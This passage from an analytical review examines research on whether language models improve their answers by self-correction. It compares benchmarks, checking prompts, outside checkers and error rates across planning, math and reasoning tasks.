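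Tie and colleagues compare every method with the plain prompt, which contains only a request for a final answer in a set format. RCI's own first prompt, however, includes an instruction to think step by step, so the middle column better indicates the accuracy of its first answers. On GSM8K, RCI scores half a point above the plain prompt but five points below the step-by-step one. On MATH and HumanEval, it scores below the plain prompt but above the step-by-step one. It scores above both prompts only on AQUA and GPQA, and below both only on CommonSenseQA and HotpotQA.

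The large gains in CorrectBench came from more elaborate methods. In chain-of-verification, the model writes questions that would test its answer, answers each one separately, and then revises. This raised the average by 5.8 points on GSM8K, but asking for step-by-step reasoning from the start raised it by 5.5. On GPQA the gain was 18.9 points, which a better first prompt doesn't explain, but the first scores are a doubtful baseline. Several models scored between 7% and 11% with the plain prompt, while guessing among GPQA's usual four options would score 25%. Perhaps the models weren't given the options, or the scoring program couldn't read many of their answers.

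Reflexion without outside tools lost between 10 and 19 points on five of the six tests where Tie and colleagues tried it. The method requires the model to issue commands, such as a search or a final answer, in a strict format, and in the paper's printed example a program rejects the model's first two commands as invalid. The losses may therefore have little to do with the model changing correct answers to wrong ones.

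CorrectBench also conflicts with the 2023 experiment by Huang and colleagues. In CorrectBench, RCI raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA by nine points, whereas Huang and colleagues found that nearly the same prompts lowered it by 34. OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times, and CorrectBench used about 100 questions where the earlier experiment used 1,221, but neither fact seems enough to explain a 43-point gap. This conflict is a reason to be careful with any single result for a single model.

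The largest recent test, which Zhang reported in September 2026, does not settle whether revision lowers accuracy. It covered 82 combinations of 29 open models and three benchmarks. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a yes/no reading test, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations. In 12 of the 20 BoolQ cases, the loss was under one percentage point. The accuracy of Mistral's Devstral-2 on BoolQ, however, fell from 91.4% to 30.5%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. That looks more like a formatting failure, or a tendency to reverse every answer, than poor judgement about individual questions.

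The gains on GSM8K are suspect too. Llama-3.1-8B gained the most, 25.5 points, but it started at 17.4%, and the same model scored 81.6% in CorrectBench with a plain prompt. Some of Zhang's runs limited a reply to 256 tokens (roughly 190 words), which could cut a worked solution short, although Zhang doesn't link the low scores to this. Whatever the cause, a model that can score 80% but starts at 17% is losing many points for reasons other than mistakes in reasoning, and a revised answer could regain them.

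### Tasks that gain and tasks that lose

Stav and colleagues looked for the kinds of task on which self-correction should help. Their clearest case is logic puzzles with true-or-false values. On 234 such puzzles, accuracy rose after self-correction from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large, from 60.7% to 82.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro.

These gains are far too large to be noise, but the difference between the prompts may have contributed. The first prompt asked for values that satisfy every condition. The self-correction prompt also told the model to check the conditions one by one and explained how. Stav and colleagues tested their prompts for fairness and made sure that the second added no facts about the task, but they didn't test a first prompt that included the checking method. They also didn't compare self-correction with majority voting.

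They also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks, which allows a finer comparison. Averaged over five models, the changes ran from a gain of 16 points to a loss of four:

| Largest gains | Change in points | Losses | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles (who lives in which house) | +16.2 | Movie recommendation | −4.3 |
| Web of lies (who is telling the truth) | +13.4 | Spotting sarcasm | −3.4 |
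| Arithmetic with times and dates | +12.7 | Sports knowledge | −2.5 |
| Counting objects | +10.1 | Recognising geometric shapes | −2.1 |

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated how easy each task's answers are to verify and how much reasoning the task requires. Tasks rated higher on either measure tended to gain more accuracy from revision. The rank correlation with the gain was 0.65 for ease of verification and 0.54 for reasoning, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. Although the geometric shapes task was rated high on reasoning, it lost accuracy. The accuracy of the first answers had almost no relation to the gain.

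This fits most of the other results. Self-correction usually lowered accuracy on CommonSenseQA and BoolQ, which require a judgement that a model can only repeat, while a zebra puzzle contains clues that the model can check its answer against. Self-correction should also help with school mathematics, because a model can redo the arithmetic, but it has raised accuracy in some tests and lowered it in others. The result seems to depend on the quality of the first prompt.

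The results on the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard are also relevant to model strength. The breaking and fixing rates here are calculated from the four outcomes that Stav and colleagues report for 400 questions.

| Model | First accuracy | Revised accuracy | Breaking rate | Fixing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 27.8% | 26.5% | 35% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 38% | 20% |
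| DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.0% | 42.8% | 8% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 42.0% | 47.8% | 23% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 85.1% | 3% | 25% |

Gemini 3 Pro, by far the strongest model, changed the smallest share of its right answers to wrong ones. If stronger models were more over-confident in their revisions, that share should have been larger for the stronger models in the table. Five models from four companies are weak evidence of a trend, and part of the difference must come from lucky guesses, which make up more of a weak model's right answers. Still, these results do not resemble the pattern that Zheng and colleagues proposed for trip planning.

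Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave 500 mathematics problems to each of three models and found that GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% of its errors, while the much stronger DeepSeek fixed only 16.7%. Li suggests that the errors a strong model still makes are harder to repair. But DeepSeek's first answers were right on 94% of the problems, which left about 30 errors. It fixed about five of them, and fixing three more would have matched GPT-3.5's rate.

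Some over-revision is specific to one model on one task. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue meant to lead a partner to certain words. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue on 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. In Hangman, the same model changed only 2% of its moves.

### Whether the check or the repair failed

Scoring first and revised answers shows the net effect of a self-correction prompt but not which step failed. The model may mark a wrong answer as correct, or identify the error but fail to fix it. It may also change a right answer to a wrong one by reporting a fault that isn't there or by making a mistake while rewriting. These failures need different remedies, and telling them apart requires reading the critiques or scoring the checking step separately.

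In *MatSciBench*, Zhang and colleagues sorted the failures by cause. Of the right answers that became wrong, 69.6% did so after the model reported a problem that didn't exist. Needless changes to rounding or precision accounted for another 8.7% and new calculation errors for 6.9%. Of the wrong answers that stayed wrong, the model repeated 56.1% and replaced 28.1% with a different wrong answer. Most of the changes from right to wrong therefore began with a mistaken check. The repeated wrong answers also suggest poor checking, although a model can also repeat an answer because it sees a fault and can't think of anything better.

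Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, directly scored how well models check their own answers. They gave eight open models up to 100 questions from each of six tests in mathematics, science and common sense. Each model wrote its reasoning one step at a time and then judged whether its answer was right. If it judged the answer wrong, it identified the first bad step and continued again from the step before it, and it could repeat this several times.

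When the models judged their own answers, they caught 68.3% of the wrong ones but rejected about a third of the right ones. They broke 10.9% of their right first answers and fixed 6.2% of their wrong ones. Samanta and colleagues also had each model judge every answer nine times. When models revised an answer only if all nine judgements were unfavourable, the breaking rate fell to 6.0% and the fixing rate to 3.5%. When one unfavourable judgement was enough, the rates rose to 21.4% and 8.1%. Every rule tested broke a larger share of right answers than it fixed of wrong ones.

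Models repaired answers much better when an answer key was used to identify the wrong ones. Accuracy then rose by 20–40%, though using the key also meant that right answers could not be made wrong. The models still had to find the bad step themselves, and larger models did so more precisely, as measured against the consensus of three stronger models. Restarting from before the first error was two to four times as likely to reach the right answer as restarting with the error kept. These models' weakness was therefore in deciding whether an answer needed repair.

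The models' behaviour gave some warning of a bad revision. In cases where a model judged its answer wrong but couldn't name a faulty step, 51.3% of the answers that were right at first had been made wrong. The figure was 77.4% when the model ran out of attempts without approving an answer. Samanta and colleagues added a rule that restored the first answer in both situations, and more answers then went from wrong to right than went from right to wrong.

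## Planning experiments that score the model's checking separately

In planning, a program can grade both the plans a model writes and its verdicts on whether plans are correct. Replacing the model's verdicts with the program's shows how much of a poor result comes from the model's checking. A group at Arizona State University used both methods on GPT-4.

### A loop with a replaceable judge

Valmeekam and colleagues ran GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems in a loop:

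1. GPT-4 receives the rules, one solved example and a new problem, and writes a plan.
2. In a separate query, GPT-4 receives the rules, the problem and the plan, and judges whether the plan is valid. If it finds a fault, it describes it in its own words.
3. If the verdict is "valid", the loop stops and the plan becomes the final answer.
4. Otherwise the criticism goes into a new prompt, and GPT-4 writes another plan. After 15 rounds the loop stops anyway, and the latest plan counts.

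In a second version, the validator VAL does step 2. The planner, the problems and the round limit stay the same, so any difference in accuracy must come from the judge's verdicts or criticism. The trip-planning experiment couldn't separate these, because each model found the error and repaired the plan in a single reply.

| Judge | Valid final plans | Average number of plans written |
|---|---|---|
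| None (first plan counts) | 40% | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 | 55% | 3.48 |
| VAL | 88% | 4.18 |

Self-correction raised accuracy by 15 points here, to 55%, which is a loss only against the 88% achieved with VAL, an outside checker. Valmeekam and colleagues write in their results section that self-critique slightly outperforms a single plan, but in the abstract they write that it "appears to diminish plan generation performance", especially compared with an outside checker. Later papers have repeated the negative claim. For example, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) cites research on this loop as showing that self-critique degrades plans.

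As a judge, GPT-4 could accept a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or reject a right one (a false rejection). The planning papers call these false positives and false negatives. GPT-4 accepted 38 of the 45 invalid final plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones.

GPT-4 appears to approve almost any plan in these figures partly because the scores cover only the last plan of each loop. A loop ends when GPT-4 accepts a plan, so most final plans are ones it accepted. When it rejected a plan, rightly or wrongly, a new plan usually replaced it and the rejection was not counted. The loops produced about 348 plans, most of which were therefore never scored. A safer measure is the share of approvals that were wrong. GPT-4 approved 92 final plans and 54 of them were valid, so about two in five approvals were wrong.

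### Four tasks and two kinds of error

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025), the published version of their 2024 paper, extended the experiment to four tasks: Blocksworld, a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld, graph colouring, and the Game of 24. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 1, 1, 4 and 6, one solution is 1 × 1 × 4 × 6.

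Each task had 100 problems. To measure the two error rates, the researchers also had GPT-4 judge a separate set of solutions, most of which they had constructed. Some were correct, some contained a deliberate fault, and some were random.

| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Accuracy with GPT-4 as judge | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
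| Accuracy with an outside checker that names the first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| GPT-4's false rejections, as a share of right answers | 20.7% | 95.8% | 15.5% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4's false acceptances, as a share of wrong answers | 10.4% | 6.5% | 18.6% | 0.5% |

The Blocksworld scores of 40% and 55% match those from 2023, so they presumably come from the same run and don't count as a replication.

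Self-correction did worst on graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected almost every correct answer. On Mystery Blocksworld it rejected 495 of the 500 test plans. Because most of the plans were invalid, it still judged 79.6% of them correctly, but rejecting every plan would have scored 79.4%. On graph colouring it judged 72.4% of the answers correctly, and rejecting every answer would have scored 76.4%.

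The Blocksworld rate of 15.5% combines two very different figures. GPT-4 rejected 22 of the 100 valid plans that the researchers had constructed, but only 2 of 55 valid plans that it had written itself. The second figure better fits a loop in which GPT-4 judges its own work, and it helps to explain why accuracy rose. It may be too favourable, though. GPT-4's own plans in this test were valid more often than its first answers, so some of them probably came from later rounds, after the judge had already filtered them. (The Blocksworld results also contain an inconsistency. The listed errors imply that GPT-4 judged 82.4% of plans correctly, while the paper gives 71.8%. The count of false rejections is the same in the summary and in the detailed results.)

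### How the loop loses a right answer

Suppose GPT-4's first plan is valid. If the judge accepts it, the loop stops with a valid plan. If the judge wrongly reports that some block wasn't clear, GPT-4 has to write another plan. The new plan may be invalid, and the loop can then end on an invalid plan.

If the first plan is invalid, a false acceptance ends the loop with a wrong answer, but the answer would have been wrong without the loop too. So only a false rejection can make the final answer worse than the first one. A false acceptance does prevent a repair, which is the main reason accuracy on Blocksworld was 55% with GPT-4 as judge and 88% with VAL. It can also make an earlier loss permanent if the judge accepts an invalid plan that replaced a valid one.

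The Game of 24 shows how false acceptances can cancel the benefit of extra attempts. Only about 5 in 100 first answers were right. At the measured rates, GPT-4 would accept about four of those and about ten of the 95 wrong ones, so most loops that ended in the first round would end on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 5% to 3% when GPT-4 checked its own answers. That difference is only two problems and could be chance, but the loop reached 38% with an outside checker, so it had much to gain from better checking.

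On graph colouring, GPT-4 would have wrongly rejected about 15 of the 16 correct first answers, but some loops should have found another correct answer later. If each new colouring had been as likely to be correct as the first, the final score would have been about 13%, given the published error rates. The actual score was 2%, so the later colourings must have been less likely to be correct than the first ones.

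GPT-4's criticism probably made its answers worse. Stechly and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-4 had to colour 14 points with three colours so that no two points joined by a line had the same colour. Its second attempt contained one clash, between points 3 and 11, which it could have fixed by changing the colour of point 3. Its critique missed that clash and named three other pairs of points, none of which were joined. Its next colouring had two clashes. When GPT-4 judged 100 correct colourings, 72 of its critiques included lines that didn't exist. In the Game of 24, one critique gave (11 − 2) × 5 + 8 as the correct answer, but that equals 53, not 24.

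Stechly and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to check step by step before giving a verdict. In the Game of 24, this cut false rejections from 20.7% to 4.3% and false acceptances from 10.4% to 0.2%. Accuracy with GPT-4 as judge rose from 3% to 32%, close to the 38% with the outside checker. Because the change was to the judge's prompt, the gain is good evidence that poor checking had caused the earlier failure. Step-by-step reasoning may not explain all of the gain, because the new prompt also lists the four numbers that the answer has to use, and the printed version of the old one doesn't.

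The same change did little for the other tasks. On graph colouring, GPT-4 still rejected 60.2% of correct answers, and the loop solved none of the 100 problems. On Blocksworld, it accepted fewer invalid plans but rejected more valid ones, and accuracy fell from 55% to 53%. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* later reported gains on Blocksworld from a similar loop with different checking instructions.

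### Guessing again without criticism

An outside checker gives reliable verdicts and can also identify the errors in an answer. To find out how much this error feedback adds, Stechly and colleagues removed it. They gave GPT-4 the original question repeatedly, with no record of its earlier attempts, until the checker accepted an answer or GPT-4 reached the limit on guesses.

| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
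|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checker, up to 15 fresh guesses | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| Outside checker, up to 25 fresh guesses | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
| Checker says only "wrong", up to 15 rounds | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Checker names the first error, up to 15 rounds | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Majority voting over 15 answers, no checker | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

Repeated guessing kept most of the gain on every task. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes largely from having enough guesses and a reliable checker. Fresh guesses also use less compute, because the prompt doesn't grow with each failure.

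They also write that the level of detail in the feedback made very little difference. That holds for three of the tasks but not for Blocksworld, where naming the first error gave 87% and saying only "wrong" gave 60%. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction, 86% against 74%, on 50 problems. A precise report such as "this block is not clear at step two" apparently helps GPT-4 repair a Blocksworld plan.

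GPT-4's verdicts probably helped it to select better plans on Blocksworld, where self-correction gained 15 points. Valmeekam and colleagues had suggested that the gain might instead come from having several attempts, but voting over 15 attempts reached only 42%, while self-correction reached 55% with fewer than four plans on average. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, since a problem can have several valid plans and these split the vote.

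### Outside checkers with other models

The same group turned this finding into a general design in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), where a model proposes plans and outside critics decide which ones to release. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested the design on the trip problems from *NATURAL PLAN*. Programs checked each plan's format, the lengths of the stays, the flights, and whether the traveller was in the right city for each event. The model had up to ten rounds.

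| Model | First answer | With outside checkers | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.2% | 12.1% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 40.0% | 36.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.4% | 47.0% | 7.6 |

GPT-4o therefore had a considerable ability to repair trips, despite its very low first score. Its typical errors were nonexistent flights and wrong dates, which are the kinds of fault these programs report. Each new prompt also repeated the five solved trips, which Zheng and colleagues' self-correction prompt left out. Either difference could help explain why revision raised accuracy here but lowered it in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

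These gains show that some stronger models make much better use of extra attempts, but not whether stronger models are worse at self-correction, because a reliable checker never sends back a valid plan. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tried the method on two early OpenAI reasoning models. On 110 Blocksworld problems that need at least 20 steps, o1-preview's accuracy rose from 24% to 98% within seven rounds, while the smaller o1-mini's rose from 1% to 10% in four rounds. On ten-city trip-planning problems, o1-preview's accuracy rose from 4% to 15.5% in four rounds. The researchers stopped there because 200 trips had cost $535.

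### Stronger and weaker judges

The two experiments that scored judging separately tested only GPT-4, so they can't show whether stronger models lose more accuracy from self-correction. To find out, researchers would need to compare how often several models reject their own valid plans.

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) come closer to this in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 only whether each plan from a simplified version of *PlanBench* was valid. GPT-4o rejected 32% of the valid plans, while GPT-5 rejected 0.35%. The paper's other figures imply that GPT-4o accepted about 3% of the invalid plans and GPT-5 about 0.5%.

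On this test, the stronger model was far less likely to find fault with a valid plan. In the loop described above, a judge as accurate as GPT-5 would almost never lose a right answer. But the models were judging plans from the benchmark, not their own. GPT-5 is also a reasoning model, so its advantage may come more from training to reason at length than from general strength. Finally, the test states its rules in full, unlike the trip problems.

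Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared a weaker and a stronger model from each of two companies. They tested a version of *Self-Refine* in which the model criticised its own plan for up to three rounds, but could report only mechanical faults such as an unknown name or a missing argument. On 40 solvable planning tasks, the results were:

| Model | One direct answer | With self-criticism |
|---|---|---|
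| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o (stronger) | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite (weaker) | 25.0% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (stronger) | 45.0% | 50.0% |

Only the weaker model in each pair lost accuracy, which is the reverse of the trip-planning result. But no model's accuracy changed by more than two tasks, and the direct answers come from separate runs, so this is very weak evidence.

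In another part of the study, the models acted one step at a time, and an illegal action ended the attempt. Adding a critic, a second copy of the same model that reviewed each action before it was taken, never raised a model's success rate. GPT-4o's fell from 40% to 35% and GPT-4o-mini's from 7.5% to zero. The critic let most illegal actions through. Across the four models, they ended 66% of attempts with the critic and 67% without it. But 15% of attempts with the critic ran out of steps, compared with 0.6% without it, because each rejected action used up a step.

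### Corrections collected in advance

*Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* (Kumar and Cohen, 2026) also uses a reliable checker, but to prevent errors before the model answers. The model first attempts a set of training problems. A symbolic evaluator, a program that encodes the rules, follows each plan until the first illegal action, then adds a short example to the prompt showing which actions are legal in that situation. If the plan walks east through a wall, for instance, the example lists the possible moves from that square. On new problems, the model receives the collected examples and answers once, with no checker.

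The main tests used DeepSeek V3 and included five-block Blocksworld and finding a path between two rooms on an 8×8 grid. The figures are the shares of plans that were valid and reached the goal.

| Method | 8×8 grid | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting over 5 answers | 45% | 31% |
| Self-criticism, up to 5 rounds | 44% | 49% |
| Kumar and Cohen's prompt, no corrections | 33% | 48% |
| The same prompt with corrections from 60 problems | 89% | 66% |

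The corrections worked much better than self-criticism on both tasks. On the grid, the prompt reached 89% with about 2,000 characters of corrections, while 20,000 characters of complete solved examples reached only 9%. Part of that gap comes from other differences between the prompts, since the structured prompt already reached 33% without corrections. Still, a model can fail to apply a rule that its prompt states in full, and a few examples that address the errors it makes can help.

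All four models that Kumar and Cohen tested improved on a 10×10 maze, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained the most, from 10% to 76%. Their approach doesn't always need a special format, since corrections written in plain English raised Claude Haiku 4.5 from 19% to 59% on the maze with an ordinary step-by-step prompt. *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (2026) instead keeps using the checker while the model solves each new problem. Besides looking for errors in the plan, the system infers which goal the plan seems designed to reach and reports any mismatch with the real goal.

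Kumar and Cohen also tested unreliable corrections. Haiku solved 55% of the mazes with accurate corrections, but only 35% when they randomly corrupted half of them. It also solved 35% when a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the corrections in place of the symbolic evaluator. The evaluator still pointed to the first illegal move, so Sonnet only had to supply the correct information for that square, and it could see the whole maze.

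## Planning experiments that change the checking instructions

Stechly and colleagues told GPT-4 to check its Blocksworld plans step by step, but accuracy didn't improve. Two teams at Google later gave models much more exact checking instructions, and their results are the best evidence that self-correction can improve plans.

### Checking one action at a time

In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, released in December 2025, Bernd Bohnet and nine colleagues at Google DeepMind used models from October 2024. Most of the problems are in PDDL, a formal language that ordinary planning programs read. The model receives 16 solved problems, writes a plan, then checks and revises it up to ten times. Valmeekam and colleagues ran the same kind of loop with GPT-4.

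The checking prompt contains the rules of the task and three instructions to carry out for every action in the plan:

1. Find the action's preconditions in the rules.
2. Test whether each one is met.
3. Apply the action and write down the resulting state.

Only then does the model give its verdict, which is "correct", "wrong" or "goal not reached".

One printed example has five blocks. Block 5 sits on block 2, which sits on block 1, which sits on block 4, and block 3 stands alone. The goal is to have 3 on 2, 2 on 5, and 1 on 4. Gemini 1.5 Pro's plan starts by unstacking block 5 from block 2. The model's critique lists what this requires (5 is on 2, 5 is clear, the hand is empty) and marks each condition as true in the starting state. It then writes that the hand now holds block 5 and block 2 is clear. The next action has to fit those facts, so the model never needs to work out the whole history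 of the plan at once.

At step 9 the plan picks up block 2, although it stacked block 3 on top of it at step 6. The critique correctly rejects the plan because block 2 isn't clear, but its second reason, that block 2 isn't on the table, is false.

Gemini's third plan reaches the goal in six actions but then fails by trying to pick up block 1, which isn't on the table. Gemini identifies this error in its critique. The fourth plan, as printed, is the same as the first, but in the critique that follows, Gemini goes through a different plan of eight steps, finds no errors and approves. Either the appendix prints the wrong plan, or Gemini repaired the plan while checking it and judged the repaired version.

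### Gains on formal planning problems

Gemini's results on seven sets of problems were:

| Problems | First plan | With self-critique | With an outside checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |
| Logistics (delivering packages by truck and plane) | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
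| Logistics, harder | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-Grid (a robot crossing rooms, with keys) | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Mini-Grid, harder | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

Accuracy rose on all seven, though the gain on the harder Mini-Grid problems is within the margin of error. When Bohnet and colleagues took a vote among five critiques of each plan, accuracy rose further, to 89.3% on the smaller Blocksworld problems and 37.8% on Mystery Blocksworld.

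On those Blocksworld problems, self-critique without voting achieved 86% of the gain possible with an outside checker. GPT-4 achieved about a third in the loop that Valmeekam and colleagues ran. The contrast is sharper on Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected nearly every valid plan and solved no problems. A perfect checker there would have added almost nothing to Gemini's self-critique, so the limit was Gemini's ability to find a plan.

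Bohnet and colleagues also tested other models. On Blocksworld with three to five blocks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o's from 42.8% to 64.2%. The gains in points are nearly identical, but Claude started with fewer wrong plans, so its error rate fell by two thirds and GPT-4o's by a little over a third. Gemma 2 27B, a much smaller Google model, improved modestly on Logistics and not at all on Blocksworld.

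The better planner of the two benefited more from self-critique, and the small model benefited least, which is the reverse of what the trip-planning experiment suggested. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models are better at improving themselves. One small model is weak evidence for a general rule, but there is no sign in these results that capable models are worse at it.

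### Removing the instructions piece by piece

Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the prompt in turn to find out which ones mattered, running Gemini on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks. From the fourth row below onwards, each prompt also leaves out everything removed in the row above it.

| Checking prompt | First plan | After the last round | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
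| Everything, with 8 worked checks and 5 votes | 57.1% | 84.6% | 14.0 |
| Everything, with 8 worked checks and 2 votes | 56.1% | 84.5% | 12.2 |
| Everything, with 8 worked checks, no voting | 56.2% | 79.7% | 6.3 |
| No worked checks | 55.7% | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| No rules of the task | 56.0% | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| No three-step instruction | 55.2% | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| Only a general request to verify the plan | 56.1% | 57.5% | 3.4 |

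Self-critique was almost useless with the general request, even though that prompt asked for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out its thinking. Telling a model to think before it judges is therefore not enough. Telling it to verify every action, and not to skip any, brought accuracy to 64.0%. The three-step instruction added another ten points, more than any other part of the prompt.

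Including the rules of the task raised accuracy by five points. The gain was small, presumably because Blocksworld is so common in training text that Gemini could supply the rules from memory. Leaving out the rules of an unfamiliar task might lower accuracy far more. The five-point gain is also not far above the noise, since changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's replies are, moved accuracy by up to 3.4 points in no consistent direction.

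The number of calls helps to explain why the general request failed. Each round without voting takes two calls, one to write a plan and one to check it, so 3.4 calls per problem means about 1.7 plans. Since 44% of first plans were wrong, Gemini must have approved many bad plans straight away. With the rules and the three steps, it wrote about three plans per problem, and each plan beyond the first raised accuracy by about 12 points, compared with two points under the general request.

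Even with the full instructions, nearly all of Gemini's checking errors were false acceptances. Accuracy could rise so far because false rejections, the only errors that can turn a right answer into a wrong one, were very rare. Bohnet and colleagues treated a tie as a rejection, so with two votes a plan had to pass both critiques. Because Gemini almost never rejected a valid plan, this strict rule did little harm, and two votes did as well as five. A similarly strict rule did far more harm to the models that Samanta and colleagues tested, which often rejected right answers.

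### Whether the first plans were too weak

The planning prompt allowed only the plan in the answer, so Gemini wrote its first plan without any working. When it checked the plan, it described every state at length. Some of the gain may come from this working, which a better first prompt could also have produced.

Results on AutoPlanBench, which has 21 problems in each of several domains, suggest that a better first prompt could have produced some of the gains from self-critique. In the Movie domain, self-critique raised Gemini's accuracy from 3.8% to 100%, but an earlier study had reached 100% with an ordinary step-by-step prompt, presumably using another model. In Ferry, the step-by-step prompt scored 95%, while Gemini reached only 61.9% after self-critique. A better first prompt can't account for every gain, though. In Satellite, self-critique raised accuracy from 4.7% to 91.4%, while the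 step-by-step prompt scored only 50%.

Bohnet and colleagues also tried the checking templates that Stechly and colleagues had used, with one solved problem in the planning prompt instead of 16:

| Language of the problems | Template | First plan | With self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Plain | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| English | Step by step | 20.3% | 29.7% |
| PDDL | Plain | 40.3% | 47.3% |
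| PDDL | Step by step | 39.2% | 65.0% |

The step-by-step wording barely changed the first scores but greatly increased the gains, so the improvement here came from better checking and repair. The gain was also much larger in PDDL than in English. PDDL explicitly lists each action's preconditions, which a checker needs. A request for a holiday itinerary doesn't list them, so one shouldn't expect gains of 30 points there.

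These experiments don't compare self-critique with majority voting at equal compute. Voting would probably have raised accuracy much less, since it barely helped GPT-4 on Blocksworld. But counting calls understates the compute that self-critique uses, because a plan is a dozen short lines and checking it takes several hundred words.

### Trip planning with the counting rule restored

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *SETS*, ran self-correction on the trip and meeting problems from *NATURAL PLAN* itself. Their task description adds the rule for counting travel days that the original left out. The checking prompt includes solved trips and asks the model to do three things:

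1. List every constraint in the task.
2. Test the plan against each one, with reasons.
3. End with a line that calls the plan correct or incorrect.

The model writes a new plan only if it has called the old one incorrect. Chen and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model. The last two columns below are estimates calculated from their figures for the accuracy of each model's first plans and how well it detected wrong ones.

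| Task and model | First plan | After one round | After two rounds | Right plans rejected | Wrong plans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.6% | 46.1% | 49.7% | 9% | 8% |
| Trips, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.4% | 50.4% | 54.4% | 3% | 6% |
| Trips, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.1% | 87.4% | 90.1% | under 1% | 28% |
| Meetings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.6% | 54.0% | 55.7% | 19% | 20% |
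| Meetings, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.1% | 47.6% | 50.5% | 27% | 18% |
| Meetings, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.3% | 84.5% | 86.4% | 8% | 34% |

Every model improved on both tasks. The strongest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, improved most, even though it had the fewest errors left to fix. It was also the least likely to reject a correct plan and the most likely to accept a wrong one. If it was over-confident, it was over-confident in its first answers, because over-confidence in its revisions would have led it to reject correct plans instead.

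Models wrongly rejected more plans for meetings than for trips. This may be because the goal of the meeting task is to schedule as many meetings as possible, and a model can't determine whether a better schedule exists by checking any single constraint.

The instructions didn't prevent every mistake. In one printed case, a ten-day trip includes two days in Lyon, three in Amsterdam and seven in Santorini. The model marked every constraint as satisfied, including the three days in Amsterdam (days 2 to 4), but then called the plan incorrect because of Amsterdam. In another, the model approved a plan with a flight from Santorini to Stockholm, although the task offers a flight only in the other direction.

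One result in the same paper does fit the claim about stronger models. On MATH 500, a set of competition math problems, two rounds of self-correction raised Claude's accuracy by 2.0 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 4.0. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had corrected its trip plans best, was the only model to lose accuracy. It started at 94.8%, fell 3.8 points after one round, and was still 1.8 points below its starting score after two. Only 15% of the answers it rejected were wrong.

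### The same gains at equal cost

Chen and colleagues compared self-correction with other ways to spend computation, which makes their evidence stronger than most. One of the methods is their version of *Self-Refine*, in which the model checks and rewrites a single plan until it approves. Their full method, SETS, runs many such chains separately and takes a majority vote among the final plans. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the results were:

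| Method | Trips | Meetings | Calls per trip | Output tokens per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting over 100 plans | 49.9% | 48.8% | 100 | 35,000 |
| Model picks the best of 100 plans | 40.8% | 40.7% | 101 | 60,000 |
| Model checks 50 plans, then a vote among those it approves | 60.6% | 55.7% | 100 | 45,000 |
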